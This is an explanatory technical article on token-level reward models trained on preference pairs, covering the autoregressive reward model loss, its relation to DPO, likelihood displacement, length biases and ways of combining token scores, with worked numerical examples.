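# Token-level reward models: likelihood training on preference data for each dimension

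## Preference pairs, reward models and the need for token scores

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores text by how well it matches human preferences. Developers use the scores to steer language models. A reward model usually gives one score to a finished response, but a token-level reward model scores every token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. Some token-level models learn these scores from data that records only which of two whole responses was better, often with separate labels for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

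*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025) introduced the central design of this kind, the autoregressive reward model (ARM). *GenARM* uses a separate model for each quality, while two successors, *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) and *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026), use a single model for all of them.

### Tokens and the probability of a response

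A language model writes from left to right. Given the prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The generating program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the step until it reaches an end marker or a length limit. The probability of a complete response y with T tokens is therefore a product, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out:

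π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Here π denotes the language model's probabilities. If a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the response has probability 0.01, their product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. The ARM relies on this identity, because a reward in the form of a log probability is already a sum of token scores.

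### Preference pairs and the response-level reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the preferred response. In the standard procedure, a language model writes both responses and a person picks the better one. This method is useful for goals that are hard to specify because nobody has to define what makes a response good.

To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how the two are related. The Bradley–Terry model supplies it. Each response has a hidden strength p greater than zero, and the chance that a judge prefers the first of two responses is its share of their combined strength, p/(p + p′). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward r gives the form that reward modelling uses:

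P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing, and a reward of 7 is meaningless without another reward to compare it with. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences.

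Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded labels most probable. For one pair, with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the loss to minimise is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is about 0.05 when the model scores the preferred response 3 points higher than the other response and about 3.05 when it scores it 3 points lower, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training updates.

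The function r is a modified language model. At each position in a text, a language model computes a vector, the hidden state, from the tokens up to that point. Normally a final layer converts this vector into probabilities for the next token. A response-level reward model instead has a linear layer that computes a single number, a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state at the response's last token. The same network scores both responses in a pair, and the loss compares the two scores. The linear layer could also produce a number at every earlier token, but the loss never uses those numbers.

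### From a reward to a target distribution

Once there is a reward model, the obvious next step is to make the language model produce text that scores highly. Pursuing the score alone is risky, because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the people behind the labels, and some text will score well for reasons none of them had in mind. The standard objective therefore charges for every departure from the base model, the language model as it stood before:

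maximise over π: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The average is over prompts and the responses that π generates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_base(y | x)) over those responses. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the base model.

This problem has an exact solution. Lambert derives it by writing both terms as one average, changing the sign and dividing by β, which leaves the task of minimising the average of log(π/π_base) − r/β. The reward can then move inside the logarithm as a factor exp(r/β) on the base probability. After division by a constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities sum to one, the expression is again a divergence, this time between π and a fixed distribution, minus log Z(x), which π cannot affect. A divergence is smallest when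 its two distributions are equal, so the best π is that fixed distribution:

π_target(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose the base model gives only two possible responses, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and B's reward is higher by 2. With β = 1 the factor on B is e² ≈ 7.4, and B's share rises from 20% to about 65%. With β = 0.5 it rises to 93%, and with β = 4 only to 29%. The quantity 1/β is thus the guidance strength. (Notation varies: Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, write β for what *GenARM* writes as 1/β, so a large β there means strong guidance.)

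Developers can aim for the target distribution in two ways. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights until its output approaches the target. This takes a lot of computation for a large model and has to be repeated whenever the preferences change. Guided generation leaves the base model frozen and applies the formula during generation. Both methods have difficulty when the reward arrives only at the end of the text.

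### Why one score per response is not enough

The formula for the target distribution applies to whole responses, but a generator has to choose one token at a time. In principle, the probability of a candidate token is the total target probability of all complete responses that begin with the text so far plus that token, divided by the total for all those that begin with the text so far. Rashid and colleagues point out that the number of responses in these sums grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and ten tokens left to write, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁴ continuations.

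Training a reward model on complete responses does not justify using it to score unfinished ones. Rashid and colleagues proved that a reward model that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on complete responses may assign any value to partial ones. In their extreme case, the model outputs zero at every token except the last, where it gives the correct reward. This model still minimises the loss, but using it to guide generation would leave the base model's choices unchanged until the final token.

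The theorem shows only what could happen, and real networks might still behave sensibly on half a response. Nikulkov (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* by training standard reward models from seven language models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 90% of a public set of preference pairs and evaluating them on the rest. The models picked the preferred response in 84% to 94% of pairs when given both complete responses, and in 48% to 60% when given the first half of each, where random guessing would get 50%.

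In these data, the first half of a response usually contains enough information to choose correctly between the two responses in a pair, but standard training did not teach the model to use it. When Nikulkov added loss terms that pull the intermediate outputs towards the final score, the largest model chose correctly from first halves in 88.9% of pairs, against 60.1% with standard training.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), which studies generating text in blocks, reports a more encouraging result. On 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset with human preference labels, the scores of partial responses correlated with the scores of the finished ones, and the correlation rose from block to block. This test is weaker than Nikulkov's because it compares a reward model's early scores with its own later scores, not with human labels. Some of the rise is also to be expected, because a late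 partial response contains most of the final one. Still, the result suggests that unreliability on partial text is a matter of degree. The correlation was lowest at the opening, where the same experiment found the largest score differences between sampled alternatives, so the reward model's guidance is least reliable where it could change the outcome most.

The alternative is to generate a full continuation for each candidate token and score that, which is slow. In a timing by Xu and colleagues, a method of this type took 131 seconds to produce 128 tokens, even though it generated only 20 tokens ahead, while guidance by an ARM took 7 seconds.

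Proposals differ on what the score of a partial response should mean. Nikulkov proposes the expected final reward over possible continuations. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes the reward of the best possible continuation. An opening that usually leads to a poor answer but allows one excellent ending would get a low score under the first definition and a high one under the second. The ARM instead defines the reward of a response as the sum of its token scores, so training on complete responses shapes the token scores directly.

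### Token scores in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning works with finished responses, so it can use a response-level reward directly, but credit assignment is difficult. As *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes it, a single score at the end makes the signal sparse, and the algorithm has to determine which of perhaps several hundred tokens were responsible for it.

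*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much finer credit helps when a model is trained on several rewards at once. One task was writing database queries, with separate rewards for correct format, for a query that runs and for a query that returns the right result. A query with ">=" in place of ">" can earn the first two rewards and miss the third because of one symbol. The baseline spread each reward evenly over all tokens. The paper's method moved credit towards the tokens relevant to each reward while keeping the total for the response the same, so any gain had to come from the placement. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over six test sets rose from 71.6% to 73.2%, well beyond the variation between training runs. With a 3-billion-parameter model it rose from 67.3% to 68.6%, which is within the baseline's variation. Learning was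 also faster. The rewards came from programs that check the output, so the result supports token-level credit in general but doesn't show how good a token score learned from preference pairs would be.

Nikulkov's experiments apply directly to preference rewards, where the benefit was mainly lower memory use and faster training steps. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, normally trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from a partial response. A reward model with meaningful intermediate outputs can also make this prediction. Using one frozen model for both purposes cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with comparable reward scores for the resulting text.

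### Preference dimensions and the preference vector

The labels so far have marked one response as better, but not in what respect. A preference dimension is one respect in which to compare responses, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or humour. The same pair can have opposite labels on two dimensions.

In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user asked how to post a tweet that looks as if it came from the president. A model trained on helpfulness labels explained how, including using the president's profile photo. A model trained on harmlessness labels refused and warned against misleading the public. If these responses formed a preference pair, the first would be preferred for helpfulness and the second for harmlessness. When both rewards guided the base model with equal weight, it advised against impersonation and suggested a parody account.

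Lin and colleagues state the general case. With k dimensions, each pair has k labels, one for each dimension, and the same responses therefore yield k training sets. What a particular user wants is a preference vector α = (α₁, …, α_k), a list of non-negative weights that sum to one. The reward in the objective becomes the weighted sum α₁r₁ + … + α_k r_k. With invented scores for the three answers about the tweet, the arithmetic looks like this:

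| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total, α = (0.8, 0.2) | Total, α = (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the fake tweet | 3 | −4 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| Parody account | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Refusal | −2 | 3 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A user who puts 80% of the weight on helpfulness gets the instructions, and one who weights the two dimensions equally gets the parody account, although the responses and their scores are the same for both users. Guided generation can switch between these users by changing the two weights, whereas a language model fine-tuned for the first user would have to be retrained for the second.

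## How a label on two responses trains the score of every token

An ARM has the same architecture as any other language model, and its token scores are ordinary log probabilities. But its training raises the probability of a label rather than the probability of a text, as language-model training does. Researchers call both quantities "likelihood".

### The likelihood of a text and the likelihood of a label

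Ordinary training minimises the negative log probability of a response y to a prompt x, −log π_θ(y | x), where θ is the weights that training adjusts. For a three-token response whose tokens have log probabilities of −1.0, −0.5 and −0.3, the loss is 1.8. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write that response, and it is calculated without reference to any other response.

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) describes two limits of training a machine translation model only on good examples. Fine-tuning on good translations does not teach the model to avoid ones that are nearly perfect but flawed, such as a translation that drops part of a sentence. The quality of the examples also limits the quality of the model's translations. Two automatic evaluators scored a 13-billion-parameter model's translations into English above the human-written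 ones in 73% and 60% of cases, so imitating the human versions would often have meant producing a worse translation.

The label likelihood is the probability of the recorded choice, given the prompt and both responses. Its negative logarithm, averaged over all pairs, is the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the two rewards in each pair.

If an update doubles the probability of both responses in a pair, the text likelihood of the preferred response also doubles, but the label likelihood does not change.

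### The ARM loss

The ARM defines the reward of a response as the sum of its token log probabilities:

r(x, y) = Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss, with a constant β_r called the training scale, gives

loss = −log σ(β_r · (Σ_t log π_θ(y_w,t | x, y_w,<t) − Σ_t log π_θ(y_l,t | x, y_l,<t)))

To compute the loss, the training program runs the prompt and the preferred response through the network and adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in the response. It does the same for the rejected response, subtracts the second total from the first, multiplies by β_r and applies −log σ. The prompt can include more than text. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, uses the same loss with an image as part of the input.

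Readers who implement the loss from the papers should check its sign. Lin and colleagues put a factor (−1)^z in front of β_r and define z = 1 to mean that the first of the two responses is better. The factor is then −1 when the first response wins, so minimising the loss would make the better response less probable. This is presumably a misprint, since a reward model trained that way would steer text in the wrong direction. Xie and colleagues use the same formula but set z = 0 when the first response is preferred, which gives the correct sign.

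The preferred response from above has log probabilities −1.0, −0.5 and −0.3, which total −1.8. A rejected response with log probabilities −0.7, −0.9 and −0.8 totals −2.4, so the difference is 0.6. With β_r = 0.5, the scaled margin is 0.30. The model gives the recorded label a probability of σ(0.30) ≈ 0.574, and the loss is about 0.554. A model that scored both responses equally would have a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693.

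### What the training scale does

With β_r = 0.05, the same log probabilities give a scaled margin of only 0.03, a label probability of 0.507 and a loss of about 0.678. The model is the same in both cases, but the training scale changes how strong a preference a given gap in log probability represents.

The training scale β_r therefore also determines the gap in log probability at which the loss is lowest. If judges choose one response over another 73% of the time, the loss is lowest when the scaled margin is 1, which requires a gap of 2 when β_r = 0.5 and 20 when β_r = 0.05. A smaller β_r thus produces an ARM with more extreme probabilities, if training runs long enough to reach them.

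A large β_r also has a drawback, because the log probabilities of long responses differ a great deal before any preference training. Two 100-token responses with average token log probabilities of −1.0 and −1.3 differ by 30 in total log probability. At β_r = 0.5 the scaled margin is 15. If the more probable response is the preferred one, the pair contributes almost nothing to training, and if it is the rejected one, the pair contributes at full strength. At β_r = 0.05 the scaled margin is 1.5, and the pair contributes in either case.

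The training scale β_r also affects generation. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the ARM's log probability equals the Bradley–Terry reward divided by β_r, plus a constant for each prompt. At the same guidance strength 1/β, an ARM trained with β_r = 0.05 then shifts the base model ten times as far as one trained with β_r = 0.5. ARMs trained with different scales score in different units, which matters when a developer adds their scores.

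### One weight for every token in the pair

Write Δ for the difference between the two totals. The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), so the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss:

∇loss = −β_r · (1 − σ(β_r Δ)) · (Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_w,t | x, y_w,<t) − Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_l,t | x, y_l,<t))

Training moves the weights against this gradient. Every token of the preferred response receives an upward push on its log probability, and every token of the rejected response receives a downward push. The factor β_r(1 − σ(β_r Δ)) multiplies all of them alike. In the example it is 0.5 × 0.426 ≈ 0.213 for each of the six tokens. With β_r = 0.05 it is about 0.025. (The smaller number need not mean slower learning, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients.)

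The weight on a pair is close to β_r when the model ranks the two responses in the wrong order by a wide margin, and close to zero when it ranks them correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a gradient of the same form for a related loss. When they weighted all pairs equally instead, the language model could degenerate.

Within a pair, the label doesn't indicate which token mattered. If one wrong date made a 200-token answer lose the comparison, the training loss pushes down the scores of all 200 tokens with equal weight.

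Equal weight also gives the first few tokens only a small share of the total. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) measured log probabilities by position on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and found them much lower for the opening tokens, where the model is least certain what to write. The paper argues that because losses of this kind treat all tokens equally, the many later tokens outweigh the early ones. This weakens the training signal at the opening, where guidance can change the outcome most.

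### Where differences between token scores come from

A trained ARM nevertheless gives different tokens different scores, and training changes those scores by different amounts. This is partly due to how a language model computes probabilities. It gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Except at the point where the two responses diverge, the direct push on a token's own logit is the shared weight times (1 − p), where p is the token's current probability. In the example, the last preferred token has a probability of 0.74, and its logit is pushed up by 0.055. The second rejected token has a probability of 0.41, and its logit is pushed down by 0.126. The pushes differ in size because the model found one token less likely than the other, not because of the judge's reasons.

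Cancellation produces more useful differences. If both responses begin with the same words, those tokens occur after the same context, and the upward and downward pushes on their scores cancel exactly. In the pair "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Lyon", the first three words drop out of the gradient and only the city remains, so the label in effect picks out the city token.

Once two responses have diverged, identical words no longer cancel exactly, because they follow different contexts. But the same network computes all the probabilities, and similar contexts produce similar hidden states, so an update to a word's score in one context also affects its score in similar ones. Over many pairs, a neutral phrase appears about as often in preferred responses as in rejected ones, so the updates that raise and lower its score roughly balance. An insult appears mostly in responses that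 lost on harmlessness, so training lowers its score on that dimension. Because the ARM learns its token scores from these regularities, it needs many pairs in which the relevant feature varies independently of everything else. If the more helpful response in every pair happened to open with "Certainly", training would raise that word's score too.

A single pair doesn't determine how a response's total score is divided among its tokens. In the example, the preferred response's token scores add up to −1.8, and scores of −1.6, −0.1 and −0.1 would give the same total and the same loss. But scoring the first token −1.6 instead of −1.0 lowers the total of every other response that begins with it by 0.6, and other pairs with that opening can show whether this is right.

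A response-level reward model's outputs on partial responses can take any value without affecting the loss, but an ARM's token scores are constrained because its probabilities at each position must sum to one. If the data determined the probability of every complete response, they would also determine every token score, because the probability of a partial response is the sum of the probabilities of all complete responses that start with it. Real datasets contain a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so the other probabilities depend on how the network generalizes.

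### The ARM loss as DPO without a reference model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the target distribution, with a reference model π_ref in place of the base model. The reference is a fixed language model, normally the one from which training starts. Solving the formula for the reward, with π for the target distribution, gives

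r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The term with Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it disappears when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of the other. What remains is the DPO loss:

−log σ(β · log(π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))

Now suppose the reference gives every response the same probability. The two reference terms are equal and cancel, and the result is the ARM loss, with DPO's β in the role of β_r. (The probability has to be the same for every response. A reference that drew every token at random would make long responses less probable than short ones, and the terms would cancel only for equal lengths.)

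Xu, Sharaf and colleagues developed this loss for translation because DPO stores and runs two models, which by their count doubles the memory and processing time. They also proved that the loss without a reference model is an upper bound, up to a constant, on a DPO loss whose reference is an ideal model that reproduces the distribution of preferred responses. DPO users normally take the starting model as the reference, so the theorem does not show that dropping that reference makes little difference.

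The main advantage for a reward model that guides generation is that it doesn't depend on a particular reference model. Scoring tokens with DPO's log ratio requires running both the trained model and the reference model at every step, in addition to the base model. An ARM scores every candidate for the next token in one pass, and it can guide any base model with the same vocabulary. Lin and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide a frozen 65-billion-parameter model.

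Without a reference model, an ARM's score includes the probability the text had before preference training. DPO training starts with the trained model equal to the reference, so every log ratio is zero and all responses start with the same score. An ARM starts from a pretrained language model, so it already scores common phrasing above unusual phrasing. In the earlier example of two 100-token responses whose log-probabilities differ by 30, training at β_r = 0.05 starts with an 82% prediction that the more probable response is better. The preference data has to correct such predictions where they are wrong.

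The reference also constrains training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as an anchor that prevents large departures from the model's initial behaviour, and *Pre-DPO* (2025) attributes the weaker robustness of SimPO, another method without a reference, to the missing constraint. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), DPO outperformed reference-free methods when the constraint's strength was well chosen, contrary to earlier reports. These papers study models that write the text themselves. An ARM only modifies the choices of a frozen base model, which acts as an anchor during generation, so the missing reference probably harms an ARM less than these comparisons suggest.

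### Training cost

The ARM takes slightly longer to train than a response-level reward model. In *GenARM*, training a 7-billion-parameter ARM took 12,162 seconds, just under 4% longer than the 11,722 seconds for a response-level model of the same size. Both models process the same two responses for each pair, and nearly all the computation is in layers that both have.

The ARM is slightly larger than a response-level model because it keeps the language model's final layer. An early 7-billion-parameter model typically has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so that layer has about 131 million weights. A response-level model needs only a few thousand in its place. The difference is about 2% of the total, which agrees with the parameter counts in *GenARM*, although the paper's text gives the increase as 1%.

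### Both responses can become less probable

The ARM loss depends only on the difference between the log probabilities of the two responses. In the worked example, if the log probability of the preferred response falls from −1.8 to −4.8 and that of the rejected response falls from −2.4 to −8.4, the gap grows from 0.6 to 3.6. The loss drops from 0.554 to 0.153, even though the probability of the preferred response has fallen from 16.5% to 0.8%.

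Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). Their analysis covers the ARM loss and any other loss that is a smooth, convex, decreasing function of the difference between the two log probabilities. In their simplest experiment, they trained three language models with DPO on a single prompt, with one-token answers such as "Yes" and "No". The probability of the preferred answer fell by at least 0.21 at some point in every run. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

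A token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the hidden state. Training on one pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors are (2, −1) for "No", (2, −2) for "Never" and (2, 2) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 1), and moving the hidden state by that amount changes the logit of "No" by −1, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by +2. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as the label requires, but it raises "Yes" relative to both. The more similar the two responses are, the less their difference reflects what they share, and the more an unrelated or opposite response can benefit.

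When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Near-identical pairs also occur in training for shorter reasoning. *ChainPrune* (2026), which examines why DPO and SimPO hurt reasoning when the shorter solution is preferred, notes that the log probabilities of the two solutions often rise or fall together.

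For an ARM, a fall in both probabilities does harm only through the tokens that gain probability, since nobody generates text from the ARM alone. Guided generation multiplies the base model's probability for each token by a power of the ARM's, so an ARM that ranks "No" above "Never" but "Yes" above both would steer the base model towards "Yes", even though its accuracy on the labelled pair would be perfect. The size of the effect in ARMs is uncertain, because these experiments trained the language models that produced the answers.

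Some remedies push the rejected response's probability down less strongly. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push when the response is already improbable, as measured by its average token log probability or its least probable tokens, but it applies a single factor to the whole response. *SLIME* (2026) adds a penalty for each rejected token whose probability falls too low, on the grounds that rejected responses are often fluent and partly correct. This penalty varies by token, but it depends on the token's probability rather than its part in the judge's decision.

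### Adding a language-modelling loss on preferred responses

Another common remedy brings back the text likelihood. The loss becomes

ARM loss − μ · log π_θ(y_w | x)

where μ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the added term. It pushes up every token of the preferred response with a constant weight μ, on top of the weight from the preference term. In the worked example with β_r = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, preferred tokens receive 0.313 and rejected tokens still receive −0.213. The preferred response can no longer lose probability without adding to the loss.

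Xu, Sharaf and colleagues include this term with μ = 1. Their translation model, trained on about 22,000 pairs with updates to 0.1% of its parameters, matched or exceeded GPT-4 and competition-winning systems. *SLIME* uses a similar term to prevent the model from "unlearning" the preferred response. However, the term gives limited protection against displacement. Razin and colleagues found that removing pairs with overly similar responses prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding the term did.

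Researchers have also added a language-modelling loss to reward models for a different purpose. In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained response-level models on general preferences, then on preferences specific to a domain, such as business or literature. Adding the loss in the second stage helped the models keep their accuracy on general preferences. They credit Askell and colleagues with finding earlier that such a loss helps reward models transfer to new tasks.

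That result may not carry over to ARMs. In a response-level model, one layer produces the reward and another predicts tokens, so the language-modelling loss affects the reward only through the hidden states they share. In an ARM, the token predictions are the reward, so the same loss changes the scores directly. It raises the scores of neutral words along with those of the words that made the response better, and when both responses start with the same tokens, the updates to those tokens' scores no longer cancel.

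The balance also depends heavily on the training scale. The preference term's weight never exceeds β_r and shrinks as the model learns the labels, while μ stays constant. With β_r = 0.05 and μ = 0.1, preferred tokens in the worked example receive 0.125, of which only 0.025 comes from the comparison. An ARM trained this way is mostly a language model of preferred responses, and much of its score for a token measures how common the token is in those responses, even if it is just as common in rejected ones. Lin et al. and Xie et al. give the ARM loss without the extra term.

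## Ways to score tokens and combine the scores

The ARM scores each token by its log probability and adds up the token scores to get the reward of a response. Other methods that learn from preference pairs change one or both of these design choices, which affects how much compute guidance takes and whether the model is biased towards long or short text.

### Three scores for a token

A value layer is the linear layer of a response-level reward model, applied at every position instead of only the last. The score of token t is

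r_t = w · h_t + b

where h_t is the hidden state at that token and w and b are learned weights. The score can be any number unless the designer limits it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, keep it between 0 and 1. The layer itself is tiny, and one pass over a finished response scores all its tokens, because each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point. Scoring candidates for the next token is expensive, however. A candidate has no hidden state until it is part of the input, so a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens takes 32,000 evaluations per step, and in practice a program would score only a shortlist. A layer with one output per vocabulary entry would avoid this, but it would need as many weights as the ARM's final layer.

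The ARM's score, log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t), ranges from minus infinity to zero. A language model computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each step, so one pass scores every candidate. However, the probabilities must sum to one, so training can't raise one candidate's score without lowering another's.

The log ratio, β · log(π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)/π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)), is the token reward implicit in DPO. It can be positive or negative, and it reaches its upper limit of −β · log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) when the trained model gives the token a probability of 1. It can also be computed for the whole vocabulary at once, but this takes a pass through both the trained model and the reference model. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026), for example, uses the reference model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position, which it gets from the pass that DPO training already makes.

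| Token score | Range | Models to run | Scores all next-token candidates in one pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value layer | Any number, or a fixed interval | One | No, unless the layer has one output per vocabulary entry |
| Log probability | Zero or below | One | Yes |
| Log ratio | Positive or negative, with an upper limit at each token | Two | Yes, with one pass through each model |

The log ratio measures only how much preference training changed a candidate's probability, so it can rank candidates in the opposite order from the log probability. Suppose training leaves one candidate's probability at 0.6 and raises another's from 0.01 to 0.02. The first has the higher log probability (−0.51 versus −3.91), but the second has the higher log ratio (0.69 versus 0, with β = 1).

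### Sums of positive scores favour long responses

Yang and colleagues learn token scores from rankings of several responses to one prompt. If the responses, from best to worst, have combined scores e₁, …, e_K, the probability of that ranking is

P(ranking) = Π_k exp(e_k) / (exp(e_k) + … + exp(e_K))

This is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first picking the best of all the responses, then the best of the rest, and so on. With combined scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first choice has probability 0.665 and the second 0.731, so the ranking has probability 0.486. With two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. In the reported experiments, training on three or more responses at a time generally worked better than training on pairs.

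The combined score could be the sum of the token scores. This choice comes from robotics, where it makes sense for tasks such as staying upright for as long as possible, because a longer run should get a higher total. In text, it creates a length bias. Suppose an untrained model gives every token a score near 0.5. A 40-token response then totals 20 and a 20-token response totals 10, so the model initially assigns a 99.995% probability to the longer one being better. To reverse this preference, training has to make the shorter response's average token score more than twice that of the longer one.

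Yang and colleagues propose three other ways to combine the scores of a response with T tokens:

- average: (C/T) · Σ_t r_t
- soft maximum: C · τ · log Σ_t exp(r_t/τ)
- soft minimum: −C · τ · log Σ_t exp(−r_t/τ)

C is the average length of the responses being compared, and it keeps the result on roughly the same scale as a sum. The temperature τ, which the paper writes as β, controls how closely the soft maximum and minimum follow the highest and lowest scores. The maximum is based on the idea that one keyword can make a text succeed, while the minimum suits texts that a single bad passage can spoil.

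They tested all four on news summarisation with T5-small, a small language model. An automatic measure, Meteor, ranked three generated summaries of each article. The token scores learned from these rankings then determined how much weight each word of the human-written summary received in ordinary training. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap with the human summary, on two datasets:

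| Combination | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| No token weights | 38.88 | 31.79 |
| Sum | 40.70 | 33.27 |
| Average | 40.94 | 33.62 |
| Soft minimum | 40.78 | 33.57 |
| Soft maximum | 39.98 | 32.50 |

The average beats the sum by only 0.24 and 0.35 points, although the standard deviation over three training runs never exceeds 0.09. Yang and colleagues say the soft maximum did poorly because a few keywords can hardly identify a good summary.

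The formulas suggest response length as another explanation. If all T tokens have the same score r, the soft maximum is C(r + τ log T) and the soft minimum is C(r − τ log T). The experiments use τ = 2, so doubling the length adds 1.39C to the soft maximum, while raising every token from the worst possible score to the best adds only C. As written, the soft maximum strongly favours long responses and the soft minimum strongly favours short ones, though the paper presents the minimum as unaffected by length. Averaging the exponentials instead of adding them would remove the τ log T term.

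The second task was to find a short prompt that makes a language model classify news stories or reviews correctly. Every prompt had exactly five tokens, so there was no length effect. On news topics the soft maximum reached 83.3% accuracy and the sum 82.8%, with standard deviations of about 1.5 points, so the experiment gives little support to the keyword idea. When Yang and colleagues replaced the learned token scores with one learned score per response, the method no longer had a clear advantage over earlier ones in either task.

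### Averages and minimally edited responses

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, also use the average, (1/T) · Σ_t r_t, but their main change is to the data. They asked Claude-2, Anthropic's language model, to improve each rejected response with as few edits as possible, then used the edited version as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. In their example, the original response names iron as the third most abundant element in the Earth's crust. The edit changes this to aluminium, replaces a later sentence about iron, and leaves the rest unchanged. Each preference label still compares two whole responses, but most of the difference between them is now relevant to the label.

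With averaged scores, the margin between the two versions is

(1/T_w − 1/T_l) · (sum over unchanged tokens) + (1/T_w) · (sum over new tokens) − (1/T_l) · (sum over replaced tokens)

The first term disappears if both versions have the same length and the unchanged tokens keep their scores. Xu, Qiu and colleagues assume both conditions and acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that the method assigns rewards correctly. Neither condition holds exactly, because edits often change the length, and the network can score an unchanged word differently when the text before it has been edited.

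The scores of a shared opening cancel exactly when token scores are summed, but only partly when they are averaged, if the versions differ in length. If the preferred version has 40 tokens and the rejected one 50, each token of the shared opening keeps a weight of 1/40 − 1/50 = 0.005, a fifth of the 0.025 that a new token in the preferred version gets. Training therefore raises the scores of opening words merely because the preferred version is shorter.

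The test used a 7-billion-parameter language model that PPO trained against each reward. Claude judged its answers against those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model:

| Reward used for PPO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Response-level, original pairs | 46.5% ± 1.8 |
| Response-level, edited pairs | 51.2% ± 1.8 |
| Token-level, edited pairs | 51.6% ± 1.8 |

Nearly all of the 5.1-point improvement came from the edited data. The token scores added 0.4 points, well within the margin of error, but they shortened the PPO stage from four hours to two. Part of the gain from editing may reflect Claude's preferences, since one version of Claude made the edits and Claude judged the results.

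Edited pairs would increase the risk of likelihood displacement for an ARM, because the two responses in each pair are nearly identical by design. A value layer doesn't have this problem at the output, because its scores don't have to add up to a fixed total.

### Sums of log probabilities favour short responses

Log probabilities are never positive, so every extra token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. For example, if a 40-token response has an average log probability of −1.0 and a 20-token response has an average of −1.2, the sums are −40 and −24. The shorter response therefore has the higher summed reward, although its tokens are less probable on average. Using the average as the reward would reverse the ranking.

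The gap of 16 gives a scaled margin of 0.8 at β_r = 0.05 and 8 at β_r = 0.5. The averages differ by only 0.2, so a loss based on averages needs a much larger scale to produce similar margins.

A log ratio starts at zero for every token and can become positive or negative, with no built-in direction. A longer response still has more terms, so its total can move further from zero either way.

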